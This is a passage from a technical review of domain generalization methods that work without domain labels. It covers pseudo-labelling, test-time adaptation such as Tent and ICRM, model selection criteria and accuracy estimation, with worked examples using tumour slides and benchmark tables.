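The usual first stage is contrastive learning. The network makes the features of two altered copies of one image similar and pushes the features of different images apart. Lee, Kim and Lee (2025), in *DomCLP*, explain why this goes wrong on mixed domains. Write the features of an image as $z=c+d$, where $c$ describes the content and $d$ the domain, and assume for simplicity that the two parts are perpendicular. For a photo and a sketch of similar dogs, the content is the same, and

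$$z_1\cdot z_2=\lVert c\rVert^2+d_1\cdot d_2.$$

Training minimizes this product. The network can reduce it by shrinking the content and exaggerating the difference between photo and sketch, which is the opposite of what domain generalization requires.

Both methods therefore push images apart only if they come from the same domain. Two photos share the features of photos, so the network has to tell them apart by content. The table compares Zhang and colleagues' method, DARLING, with SimCLR, an ordinary contrastive method that ignores domains. It shows average accuracy on unseen styles, with the share of training images that had class labels.

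| First stage | DomainNet, 1% | DomainNet, 10% | DomainNet, 100% | PACS, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.83 | 10.53 | 31.85 | 16.13 |
| SimCLR, no domain labels | 14.74 | 23.10 | 42.29 | 40.68 |
| DARLING, domain labels | 13.93 | 23.91 | 46.18 | 39.20 |

SimCLR provides most of the benefit. Domain labels add almost four points when all DomainNet images have class labels, but DARLING does slightly worse in two of the four columns. Lee and colleagues report larger gains for DomCLP, which also needs domain labels, of up to 11.3% on PACS and 12.32% on DomainNet with 1% of class labels.

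Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Domain-Specific Bias Filtering for Single Labeled Domain Generalization*, consider a central hospital with diagnosed skin images and several local hospitals with undiagnosed ones. Their method trains on the central hospital's images and then uses k-means to guess classes for the local ones. It keeps each hospital's images separate, so it too requires a partition.

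Semi-supervised domain generalization assumes that a few images from every source have class labels. The standard definition, for example in *Unlocking the Potential of Unlabeled Data in Semi-Supervised Domain Generalization* (2025), lists the labelled and unlabelled images of each domain separately. *Domain-Agnostic Feature Modulation for Semi-Supervised Domain Generalization* (Amarasinghe, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) drops the domain labels of the unlabelled images, which makes its setting much closer to that of a team with merged data.

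Most methods of this kind use pseudo-labels. The network predicts a class for each unlabelled image, and if its confidence exceeds a threshold, often 95%, training treats the prediction as the true label. Mixed domains can make confident predictions wrong. Suppose the few diagnosed slides include purple tumours but no purple healthy tissue. The network's score for "tumour" is $+2$ for abnormal nuclei and $-2$ for normal ones, plus 6 if the slide is purple. A score of $s$ means a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Healthy tissue on a purple slide then scores $-2 + 6 = 4$, a probability of about 98%, so training labels it a tumour.

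| Unlabelled slide | Score | Prediction | Passes 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple, tumour | 8 | Tumour, over 99% | Yes |
| Purple, healthy | 4 | Tumour, 98% | Yes |
| Not purple, tumour | 2 | Tumour, 88% | No |
| Not purple, healthy | −2 | Healthy, 88% | No |

Only purple slides pass the threshold, and all of them get the label "tumour". The next round of training makes the tint look even more reliable. A lower threshold would help here because the two rejected predictions are correct, but lowering it generally admits more errors along with more images.

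Amarasinghe and colleagues change both the features and the threshold. They average the features of all labelled images in a class, whatever their domain, to get a prototype $P_c$. They then blend the prototypes of similar classes,

$$R_c=\frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Sim}_{cj}\,P_j}{\sum_j \mathrm{Sim}_{cj}},$$

where $\mathrm{Sim}_{cj}$ is the similarity between the prototypes of classes $c$ and $j$. The network mixes part of $R_c$ into each image's features before classifying it. Features that vary a lot within a class start with a low weight, which relies on much the same assumption as the method of Wang, Pan and Shi. Less confident pseudo-labels still count in training, but with a smaller weight. Compared with the baseline, pseudo-label accuracy rose by 3.3% and the share of unlabelled data in use by 4.1%.

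Averaging over domains removes domain information only if the classes are spread evenly across the domains. If 90% of the tumour samples and 10% of the healthy samples came from the hospital with the purple scanner, the tumour prototype would be much more purple than the healthy one. Moving each image's features towards its class prototype would then strengthen the association between tint and class.

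## Adapting at test time when the incoming domain is unknown

Several methods use unlabelled test inputs to adapt predictions to the domain where a model is deployed. Once the tumour classifier is running in the sixth hospital, for example, the undiagnosed slides it receives contain information about that hospital's scanner and patients. Most of these methods assume that a batch of inputs comes from a single domain, though nobody has to know which one, and some also need domain labels during training.

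### Giving the predictor a summary of its domain

Marginal transfer learning is the general form of the 2011 method for sorting blood cells, whose predictor $f(P_X,x)$ also receives the new patient's unlabelled sample. Blanchard and colleagues build the predictor from two kernels, which are functions that measure similarity:

$$f(P,x)=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,k_P(P_i,P)\,k_X(x_{ij},x).$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is cell $j$ of training patient $i$, $P_i$ is the distribution of that patient's cells, and the $\alpha_{ij}$ are learned weights. A training cell has the most influence when it resembles the new cell and its patient resembles the new patient. If $k_P$ were constant, all patients would count equally and the method would reduce to pooling.

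Blanchard and colleagues prove that the best predictor of this form is optimal in every domain if the input distribution determines the rule from input to label. They also ran tests on artificial domains that meet this condition. Each domain was an ellipse of points rotated by its own angle, and the label depended on which side of the long axis a point was on. An unlabelled batch is enough to infer the angle and therefore the rule. Marginal transfer improved as the number of domains and points grew, while pooled training did no better than guessing even with 256 domains. The average point was the same in every domain, so a summary containing only that average could not have distinguished them.

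The condition fails for annotators who disagree about the same sentences, because their input distributions can be identical.

Dubey, Ramanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Methods for Real-World Domain Generalization*, use neural networks instead of kernels. Their summary, the domain embedding, is the average of a network's features over $n$ inputs from the domain:

$$\mu(D)=\frac1n\sum_{x\in D}\Phi(x).$$

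They first train $\Phi$ to separate the recorded domains. Each step samples a few training domains, computes $\mu(D)$ for each from some of its examples, and gives every other sampled example the probability

$$p(x\in D)=\frac{\exp\big(-\lVert\mu(D)-\Phi(x)\rVert^2\big)}{\sum_{D'}\exp\big(-\lVert\mu(D')-\Phi(x)\rVert^2\big)}$$

of belonging to domain $D$. Training raises the probability of the correct domain. A classifier $F(x,\mu(D))$ then takes the embedding as an extra input and minimizes the ordinary pooled loss. For a new domain, the method averages $\Phi$ over unlabelled test inputs and needs no further training.

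AdaClust adapts DA-ERM to merged data. Adding CORAL's penalty to DA-ERM raised its average accuracy on the five DomainBed datasets from 64.1% to 64.7%. On GeoYFCC, where each country is a domain, accuracy was 22.4% without an embedding. Using the right country's embedding raised it to 23.4%, while using a random other country's lowered it by about as much, to 21.3%.

DA-ERM needs a domain partition in training and a batch from one domain at test time. The batch can be small, since accuracy on GeoYFCC declined only with fewer than 50 images. But if half the images come from one country and half from another, the batch's embedding is the midpoint of the two countries' embeddings and may describe neither. Thomas and colleagues avoid the need for a batch by using the cluster centre nearest to each input.

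### When a summary can help

In *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023) derive two conditions necessary for a batch to improve predictions. Let $S$ be the batch and $E$ the domain.

- The batch must reveal something about the domain that the single input does not: $I(E;S\mid X)>0$.
- The domain must reveal something about the label that the input does not: $I(Y;E\mid X)>0$.

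If the batch identifies the domain exactly, the second condition is also sufficient. Covariate shift violates it.

A team that still has its partition can check both conditions by training models with and without the extra information. Müller and colleagues found that their model gained nothing from batches on PACS or OfficeHome. On PACS, one image was already enough to identify the style almost perfectly. On OfficeHome, a batch helped identify the style, but knowing the style did not improve classification. Dubey and colleagues report gains of 0.9 points on PACS and 0.7 points on OfficeHome, which are close to the uncertainty of their figures.

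Batches can also help detect a new domain. Müller and colleagues measure how far a batch's summary is from the nearest summaries in the training data. If the distance exceeds a threshold, they switch from the pooled model to an invariant one. The table shows percent accuracy on Colored MNIST, where the relation between colour and label reverses in the new domain.

| Model | Training domains | New domain |
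|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 84.6 | 10.2 |
| Invariant model | 72.8 | 73.1 |
| Switching, based on a batch | 84.1 | 73.1 |
| Switching, based on single images | 84.0 | 14.0 |

Switching works even though the images are unlabelled, because the reversal also changes how often colour and shape match. They match in 65% and 70% of images in the two training domains but in only 30% in the new one. This difference is clear from a batch but not from a single image, which gives only one match or mismatch.

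A team cannot tell from the match rate which feature has become misleading. If colour agrees with the label in 10% of new images and shape still agrees in 75%, colour and shape match in 30%. In MCOLOR, where colour is the invariant feature, they also match in 30% if colour still agrees with the label in 85% of images and shape agrees in about 21%. The unlabelled batches would look the same, so test inputs do not remove the ambiguity that Lin and colleagues found in pooled training data. Müller and colleagues assume the invariant model is already available, but a team would need a partition or other outside knowledge to build it.

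Detecting an unfamiliar domain is still useful when adapting to it fails. In another experiment, they predicted bicycle rentals from the weather, with winter excluded from training. Mean squared error rose from 2.09 in the familiar seasons to 5.7 in winter with a batch summary, and from 2.21 to 6.08 without one. The summary barely improved the winter predictions, but it separated winter batches perfectly from the others, so it could have been used to warn users not to rely on those predictions.

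### Using earlier inputs as context

Averaging a batch into one vector can hide information in individual examples. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) therefore give the network the earlier inputs themselves. Their method, in-context risk minimization (ICRM), uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Each training step picks one domain and draws a sequence of examples from it. The network predicts each label $y_j$ from $x_j$ and the earlier inputs $x_1,\dots,x_{j-1}$, without their labels. At test time, inputs arrive one by one from the new domain, and each joins the context for those that follow.

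Gupta and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions, ICRM's loss in familiar domains approaches $H(Y\mid X,E)$ as the context grows. This is the lowest loss possible when the domain is known. With no context, ICRM should behave like pooled training.

The guarantee for new domains is narrower. If tumours and healthy samples form two clouds of points that move from hospital to hospital, unlabelled slides can show where the clouds are, but not which one contains the tumours. The guarantee therefore covers only new domains that are closer to some training domain than to any training domain with its two classes swapped.

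The next table shows average accuracy on unseen domains after 100 unlabelled inputs from the test domain, unless noted otherwise. Each domain is one person's handwriting in FEMNIST and an angle of rotation in Rotated MNIST. Camelyon17 contains tumour slides from several hospitals, and Tiny ImageNet-C photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur. ARM (adaptive risk minimization) summarizes the batch as a single embedding. Tent adjusts the network's normalization layers. ICRM-Mix is ICRM trained on sequences drawn from all domains together.

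| Method | Domain labels in training | FEMNIST | Rotated MNIST | Camelyon17 | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | No | 79.3 | 94.2 | 68.6 | 31.8 |
| ARM | Yes | 84.6 | 95.5 | 59.7 | 31.0 |
| Tent | No | 83.3 | 94.3 | 89.4 | 2.1 |
| ICRM, no context | Yes | 78.7 | 93.6 | 92.0 | 38.3 |
| ICRM | Yes | 87.8 | 96.2 | 90.8 | 39.2 |
| ICRM-Mix | No | 80.9 | 92.7 | 90.7 | 39.3 |

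On FEMNIST, context raises ICRM's accuracy by 9.1 points, which is strong evidence that the network uses the earlier samples of a person's handwriting. On the tumour slides, however, ICRM is 23.4 points ahead of pooled training before it has received any context, and context slightly lowers its accuracy. This gain can't come from adapting to the new hospital, and the theory doesn't predict it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context produces better features.

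The choice of network doesn't explain the gain either, since the same transformer trained without context scored 50.1% on the tumour slides, no better than guessing. Such large differences between related models suggest that accuracy on this one test hospital is unstable, so a replication with more hospitals would help.

ICRM-Mix trains ICRM without domain labels, using random mixtures of training images as context. Such a mixture contains no information about the domain of the next image, so an ideal model would learn to ignore it. Dropping the labels reduces ICRM's lead over pooled training from 8.5 points to 1.6 on FEMNIST, and turns a 2.0-point lead into a 1.5-point deficit on Rotated MNIST. It makes no difference on the other two datasets. A team with merged data could try ICRM-Mix, but the model is unlikely to adapt much to each new domain.

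### Updating the normalization layers

Another group of methods leaves training alone and changes an ordinary trained network while it is in use. Many image networks contain batch-normalization layers, which transform each channel in two steps:

$$\bar x=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad x'=\gamma\,\bar x+\beta.$$

Batch normalization first standardizes each channel using its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. After training, the network normally keeps using the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ of the training data. If a new scanner makes every slide more purple, a channel that responds to purple will have a higher mean than it had in training. The simplest remedy is to recompute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from each test batch.

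Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, add a learning step. Their method does the following for each batch.

1. It computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the batch, one layer after another, in place of the stored values.
2. It predicts the probability $p_c$ of each class $c$ for every image.
3. It computes the entropy of each prediction, $H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, which is low when the network is confident.
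4. It takes one gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower the average entropy. These are less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed.
5. It uses the new $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for the next batch.

On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial corruptions, the error at the highest severity was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with new statistics alone and 14.3% with Tent. The statistics therefore account for most of the improvement. The entropy step contributed more on ImageNet-C, where it lowered the error from 49.9% to 44.0%.

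Small batches give noisy statistics. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, Tent reached 88.0% on Rotated MNIST with batches of 25 images and 94.3% with batches of 100.

Lowering the entropy helps only if confident predictions tend to be right. When Wang and colleagues adapted a network from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error started at 71.3%, and Tent raised it to 79.8%. A classifier that relies on tint would have the same problem in a hospital where the tint has the opposite meaning, because Tent would make its confident, wrong predictions even more confident.

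Entropy is also zero if the network confidently puts every image in the same class. Wang and colleagues say they prevent trivial solutions by optimizing shared parameters over a whole batch, which makes such a collapse harder but does not rule it out. Tent's 2.1% on Tiny ImageNet-C, which has 200 classes, looks like a collapse of this kind. Unsuitable settings may be the cause, since Tent worked well on the related ImageNet-C with batches of 64 images.

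### When the stream mixes domains

Tent needs no domain partition in training, but it relies on one at test time. Wang and colleagues tested it on each type and severity of corruption separately and shuffled the images, so every batch came from one domain and contained a reasonable mix of classes.

Suppose one feature has a mean of $+2$ on slides from scanner A and $-2$ on slides from scanner B. Its value is 1 above the scanner's mean on tumour slides and 1 below it on healthy slides. The four combinations of scanner and diagnosis are equally common. The network classifies a slide as tumour if the feature's normalized value is positive.

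| Slide | Feature | Normalized with its own scanner's slides | Normalized in a mixed batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A, tumour | 3 | 1 | 1.34 |
| Scanner A, healthy | 1 | −1 | 0.45 |
| Scanner B, tumour | −1 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Scanner B, healthy | −3 | −1 | −1.34 |

Normalizing each scanner's batch separately removes the difference between the scanners, and every prediction is correct. The mixed batch has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.24, so subtracting the mean changes nothing, and dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the gap between the scanners but doesn't remove it. The network classifies every slide from scanner A as a tumour and every slide from scanner B as healthy, and half of its predictions are wrong.

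Unbalanced classes cause errors even when all the slides come from one scanner. With random noise (standard deviation 0.5) added to the feature, if half the slides in a batch from scanner A show tumours, the batch mean is 2 and the network misses about 2% of the tumours. If 90% of the slides show tumours, the mean rises to 2.8 and the network misses about 34%, because normalization treats part of the difference between tumours and healthy tissue as an effect of the scanner.

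With a single slide, a feature that has one value per slide equals its own mean, so subtracting the mean always gives zero. Channels with a grid of values still vary within the slide, but normalizing them removes the slide's overall level of purple, whether it comes from the scanner or the disease. The entropy step also has a trivial solution for one prediction, since making the most likely class certain minimizes the entropy.

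One remedy is to use networks with group or layer normalization, which compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ within each example, so other slides in the batch do not affect the normalized values. *MixTTA* (2026) notes that Tent can still update $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in such layers. A mixed batch can therefore influence later predictions through this update.

Other methods limit which examples contribute to the update. EATA excludes examples it classifies as unreliable and adds a penalty to reduce forgetting of what the network learned in training. If the filter is too strict, it leaves hardly any updates, and only the batch statistics change. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares EATA with Tent and with plain statistics updates on CIFAR-10-C, partly to test whether this happens.

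SAR (sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimization), which Niu and colleagues introduced in 2023, is designed for mixed, single-example and class-imbalanced streams. It works best with group or layer normalization. It skips high-entropy examples and seeks a flat minimum of the entropy, much as SAM does for the training loss. It needs no domain partition in training or at test time.

Filtering can prevent harmful updates but still leave predictions wrong. In the mixed batch above, the two wrong predictions are the less confident ones, so a suitable entropy threshold would exclude only those slides from the update. But the same scale and shift apply to every slide, and no single cutoff on this feature classifies more than three of the four kinds correctly. Normalizing each scanner's slides separately would solve the problem, if each slide has a record of its scanner.

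### Choosing which features to trust

Unlabelled test inputs can also help decide whether a spurious feature is safe to use. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) considers outcomes with an unobserved cause. For example, a laboratory measurement may indicate a patient's hidden condition without causing the outcome. A method that uses only causes would discard the measurement, even where it improves predictions.

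In their main example, $C_1$ is the hidden cause, $C_2$ is an observed cause and $X$ is the measurement:

$$Y=C_1+C_2+\varepsilon_Y,\qquad X=C_1-C_2+\varepsilon_X.$$

The four variables on the right are independent and each has variance 1. The best linear prediction is $C_2$ without the measurement and $1.5\,C_2+0.5\,X$ with it. The table shows the mean squared error of these two predictors in three domains.

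| Domain | Without $X$ | With $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance 8 added to $X$ | 2 | 3.5 |
| Variation of variance 8 added to $C_1$ | 10 | 3.5 |

EACS fits one predictor for each subset of the features, using the pooled data. It then measures each predictor's error in every training domain and learns to use a summary of a domain's inputs, such as variances and correlations, to choose a subset. For a new domain, it computes the same summary from unlabelled inputs and uses it to choose the subset. EACS therefore needs a domain partition in training and a batch of inputs from a single domain at test time. The training domains must also include some where a feature is unreliable, or EACS cannot learn when to drop it.

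The last two rows of the table show a limit that applies to every method of this kind. Both changes raise the variance of $X$ from 3 to 11 and leave its relation to $C_2$ unchanged. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, but the measurement should be dropped in one and kept in the other. Zuo and Wang prove that means and covariances are enough to choose among linear predictors if changes that look the same in the inputs also have the same effect on the outcome. More test inputs could not resolve the ambiguity, but a laboratory manager who knows that the measuring device has deteriorated could.

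They also compare EACS with a contextual predictor, a linear model in which every coefficient can depend on the summary. This is close to marginal transfer learning. In simulations based on the example above, the contextual predictor had a lower error than EACS in the standard setting (1.81 against 2.11). With eight irrelevant features added, its error rose to 3.02, while EACS had an error of 2.15. EACS also had the lower error (2.42 against 3.45) when the training domains contained none of the changes that occurred at test time.

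The contextual predictor had the lowest error on real bicycle-rental data, where each of 730 days was a domain and the features described the weather. Its error was 30.37, compared with 33.78 for EACS and 35.08 for pooled least squares. Invariant causal prediction, which keeps only features with a stable relation to the outcome, found none and had an error of 47.44. The summaries used the whole day's weather, so anyone making predictions in the morning would need a weather forecast.

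On census data, with each US state and Puerto Rico as a domain, both adaptive methods predicted income only slightly better than pooled least squares. The error was 0.6134 for the contextual predictor, 0.6140 for EACS and 0.6165 for pooled least squares, and these differences are small compared with the variation between groups of test states. When Zuo and Wang replaced the learned summaries with a fixed one, the error rose to 0.6152 for EACS and 1.1792 for the contextual predictor. Most of the contextual predictor's increase came from Alaska, whose summary was far outside the range of the training states. The contextual predictor's error there was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for pooled least squares.

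## Choosing and validating a model without domain labels

A method that trains without domain labels can still depend on them for model selection. Suppose 95% of validation images have a background typical of their class. One model correctly classifies 99% of these images and 40% of the others, while a second correctly classifies 93% and 85%. The first has the higher average accuracy (96% against 93%), so a team without background labels would probably choose it, even though the second is far better on images with atypical backgrounds.

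Researchers usually have group labels and use them to choose a model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that it selects the version of each method with the highest worst-group accuracy, even for methods that train without group labels. This treats the methods equally, but a team without group labels could not select models this way and should expect lower scores.

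### Three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing settings is itself a learning problem, which requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. They therefore consider a domain generalization algorithm incomplete unless it comes with a selection rule. The last column of the table shows the average accuracy of pooled training on the seven DomainBed datasets under each of their three rules.

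| Selection data | Assumption | Labels needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from all training domains, merged | The new domain resembles the training data | Class | 67.0 |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | All domains are draws from one distribution | Class and domain | 63.8 |
| Images from the test domain (oracle) | None about the new domain | Class, in the test domain | 68.9 |

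Leaving one domain out is the only selection method that requires the training partition, and it gave the worst results. Most of the gap comes from Colored MNIST, where pooled training scored 34.2% with this method and 52.0% when merged images were used for selection. Without that dataset, the two averages are 68.7% and 69.5%.

The result on Colored MNIST probably arises because the dataset has only three domains. With one hidden, leaving out another means training on a single domain. If colour predicts opposite labels in the two remaining domains, a network that learns colour from one fails on the other. The rule then favours settings that make the network learn little about colour, and perhaps little about anything else. On these benchmarks, at least, a team loses nothing on average if it cannot leave domains out.

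The oracle rule does not need the training partition either. A team could use it once it had diagnoses for some slides from the sixth hospital, but it would no longer be generalizing to a hospital without labelled data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also forbid early stopping under this rule, to limit how much a method can learn from the test domain. Most of the oracle's advantage over merged validation comes from Colored MNIST and TerraIncognita.

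Krueger and colleagues suggested choosing the settings that work best across the domains of a different dataset. For example, a team whose slides no longer have hospital names could tune its method on a public collection that still has them. Whether the settings transfer depends on how similar the two datasets are.

### Results with and without annotated validation data

Losing group labels in the validation set lowers worst-group accuracy much more for methods that infer groups from a model's mistakes. Pezeshki and colleagues list worst-group accuracies for three of these methods. Each cell gives the accuracy with validation group labels first, then without them.

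| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 78.0 / 75.0 | 77.2 / 53.0 | 70.2 / 57.3 | 50.3 / 42.2 | 68.9 / 56.9 |
| EIIL | 78.7 / 64.5 | 77.8 / 41.7 | 70.0 / 64.7 | 67.0 / – | 73.4 / – |
| JTT | 86.7 / 71.2 | 81.1 / 48.3 | 72.6 / 65.1 | 64.3 / 51.0 | 76.2 / 58.9 |
| Pooled training | 72.6 / 66.4 | 47.2 / 54.3 | 67.9 / 67.9 | 69.5 / 67.2 | 64.3 / 63.9 |

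Without annotated validation data, LfF and JTT do worse on average than pooled training. EIIL also does worse on the three datasets where it has results, averaging 57.0% compared with 62.9% for pooled training. These figures suggest that the three methods are more likely to hurt than help a team with no group labels at all.

On CelebA, removing the validation labels raises JTT's average accuracy from 88.0% to 95.9% but lowers its worst-group accuracy by 33 points. EIIL's average accuracy also rises, from 89.5% to 95.7%. One would expect these changes if the settings were chosen for average accuracy, as in the example with two models.

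Pezeshki and colleagues copied every figure in the table from earlier papers, except those for pooled training without validation labels, so the experiments may differ in more than the selection rule. Copied figures also vary between papers. Wang and colleagues, who proposed ProME, list EIIL at 83.3% on CelebA and JTT at 69.3% on CivilComments, each at least five points higher than in the table. Differences of that size could explain EIIL's drop on MultiNLI, but not the drops of 24 to 36 points on CelebA.

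The choice of when to stop training can matter a great deal by itself. On Waterbirds, the accuracy of methods that infer groups from errors falls from 79% to 68% without early stopping. Pezeshki and colleagues also tested learning to split, which searches for a division of the data on which a model generalizes badly. Changing two of its settings moved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by up to seven points in either direction.

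Liu and colleagues designed JTT for cases where group labels are too expensive to collect for the training data but may be available for a much smaller validation set. This setting is reasonable, but the benchmark validation sets are not always small. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 1,199 validation images for 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, and 82,462 validation examples for 206,175 training examples in MultiNLI.

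### Criteria that need no group labels

One substitute for worst-group accuracy is worst-class accuracy, a model's accuracy on its worst class. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models, using 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, and found this criterion "surprisingly effective" for choosing models without group information.

Pezeshki and colleagues use worst-class accuracy whenever they have no group labels, so their results for pooled training allow a direct comparison of selection criteria. The next table gives worst-group accuracies on the test set, and its columns differ only in the criterion for choosing the settings and stopping time.

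| Dataset | Worst class | Worst group inferred by XRM | Worst recorded group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4 | 66.4 | 66.4 |
| CelebA | 54.3 | 58.6 | 55.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| CivilComments | 67.2 | 64.7 | 74.0 |
| MetaShift | 64.2 | 71.7 | 69.8 |

Selecting models by worst-class accuracy gives an average of 58.3% across all seven datasets, compared with 60.1% using XRM's groups and 60.8% using recorded groups. Worst-class accuracy is a decent substitute on average, but it lowers the result by 4 to 7 points on MultiNLI, CivilComments and MetaShift. Using XRM's groups recovers the loss on MetaShift but not on CivilComments, where XRM's results also varied widely between runs (standard deviation 9.8 points).

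How well worst-class accuracy works also depends on the make-up of the validation set. If the validation set has the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that uses only the background is right on about 95% of the birds in each class. Its worst-class accuracy is therefore about 95%, although it gets every bird on an unusual background wrong. It would score higher than a classifier that is right 85% of the time in every group.

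When Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds, they placed each kind of bird equally often on land and water in the validation set. A classifier that relies only on the background is right just half of the time in each class on those images, so selecting by worst-class accuracy rules it out. But building such a balanced set from ordinary photographs requires background labels. Good results for worst-class accuracy on Waterbirds may therefore depend indirectly on the partition.

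BAM has a related stopping rule, ClassDiff. With two classes, it favours the point in training where the difference between their validation accuracies is smallest. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) reports a strong inverse relation between this difference and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, presumably because a poorly classified group usually lowers the accuracy of its class. But the relation is not guaranteed. The background classifier has a difference close to zero in both the unbalanced and the balanced validation set, so ClassDiff would rate it highly in both.

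XRM's criterion is the number of labels that its twin networks have changed by the end of training. When Pezeshki and colleagues varied the learning rate and weight decay on Waterbirds, the twins with the most changed labels led to 87.3% worst-group accuracy. Very different settings also came close to the best result, so this was not a demanding test of the criterion.

A high count can also have other causes. If a pathologist mislabels a clear tumour as healthy, the twins may confidently predict a tumour and change the label, which raises the count even without a spurious feature. Because CMNIST and MCOLOR have identical pooled data, any criterion computed from those data must select the same model for both.

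### Spending group labels on the last layer

A team that can annotate a few examples may do better to train on them than to use them only for selection. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) starts from a network $\phi$ trained on pooled data, freezes it, and fits a new last layer $w$ on annotated images. With a set of groups $\mathcal G$ and $n_g$ annotated images in group $g$, it minimizes

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(w(\phi(x_i)),y_i\big)$$

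plus a penalty on large weights. Every group counts equally, however rare it is. If the frozen features describe both the bird and the background, the new layer can learn to rely on the bird. This takes relatively few labels because the last layer has far fewer weights than the rest of the network.

Pezeshki and colleagues argue against methods that infer groups but still need annotated validation data. They point out that a team with such data can approach the best known worst-group accuracy just by retraining the last layer.

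The comparison by Wang and colleagues supports them. Over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, DFR averages 83.8%. Four methods that use validation groups only for selection average less: EIIL (76.3%), JTT (79.0%), AFR (80.4%) and correct-n-contrast (82.1%), which applies contrastive learning to a first model's mistakes. Even group DRO with group labels for the entire training set averages 83.4%. The figures come from different papers, so the 1.7-point lead over correct-n-contrast is weak evidence, but the larger leads over EIIL and JTT are more convincing.

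*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) notes that methods based on inferred groups need careful tuning on group-labelled validation data to infer those groups accurately. In its experiments, limiting group DRO to the last layer gives results competitive with applying it to the whole network, with minimal tuning and only a fraction of the group labels. Some of these experiments use group labels for just 20%, 10% or 5% of the validation set.

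Retraining the last layer also makes the first-stage settings matter less. Among the variants of ProME on Waterbirds, retraining shrank the gap between best and worst from 12.2 points to 1.25, so a team that plans to retrain can spend less effort choosing those settings.

Which annotated examples the team uses matters more. The table shows ProME's worst-group accuracy when the last layer of the same network is fitted on different data.

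| Dataset | Smallest training group | Fitted on training images | Fitted on validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 | 73.80 | 92.48 |
| CelebA | 1,387 | 87.61 | 89.44 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the large gap on Waterbirds to the small number of examples in its rarest training group, and in tests on Colored MNIST the gap shrank as the rarest group grew. Memorization may also contribute. If the network memorized the 56 images of waterbirds on land during training, their features would be poor evidence about new images of that kind. Either way, a team with few rare examples should hold some back from the first stage of training.

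Finding those examples can take a lot of work. Only about one in 20 waterbirds in the training set is on land, so an annotator who picks waterbirds at random would have to look at about 1,000 pictures to find 50. Looking first at pictures that a model misclassifies would be faster, but would miss the waterbirds on land that the model classifies correctly. The annotator also has to know that the background is the problem, which teams often don't know.

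ProME ranks its refitted networks by accuracy on the same validation images it used to refit them, so the ranking may favour a network that makes those images easy to fit over one that works better on new images. Setting aside some annotated images for the final choice would avoid this problem but would leave fewer for fitting.

### Estimating accuracy after deployment

Once the classifier is running in the sixth hospital, the team needs to know how often it is right. Without diagnoses for the new slides, the team has to infer this from the classifier's behaviour.

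The simplest estimate of accuracy on the new slides is the average probability the classifier gives its predictions. If that average is 85%, the estimated accuracy is 85%. The estimate is correct if the classifier's probabilities are accurate for the new slides. Under covariate shift, a classifier that has learned the exact probability of a tumour for every possible slide meets this condition, but real networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar images.

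Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, corrects for some of this overconfidence. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of held-out images from the merged training data. The team finds the confidence level that 90% of those images exceed, say 0.7. If 75% of the images from the sixth hospital exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy there is 75%. The method needs no domain labels, but it assumes the relation between confidence and accuracy is the same at the new hospital.

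Colored MNIST shows how this can fail. A classifier that uses only colour is 85% confident on every training image. If colour agrees with the label in only 10% of images from a new domain, its accuracy there is 10%, but it is still 85% confident on every image. Both methods would estimate no change in accuracy. Garg and colleagues proved that estimating accuracy from unlabelled data is, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier for the new domain, so every such method needs an assumption about the shift.

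Another approach compares the predictions of several networks. Baek and colleagues found in 2022 that when models' accuracy in a new domain is linearly related to their accuracy in the training domains, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows roughly the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so a team can fit the line on unlabelled slides and use it to estimate accuracy at the new hospital from accuracy on familiar data.

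This method relies on accuracy on the line, the linear relation across models between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that this relation disappears on data that expose a reliance on spurious features, where a warning would be most useful. If all the networks rely on the purple tint and its meaning reverses, their predictions will still agree but be wrong.

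A team with a domain partition could test any of these estimators by leaving out one hospital, estimating the model's accuracy there, and comparing the estimate with the accuracy calculated from the recorded diagnoses. Without a partition, the team cannot run this test, even for estimators that do not use domain labels.

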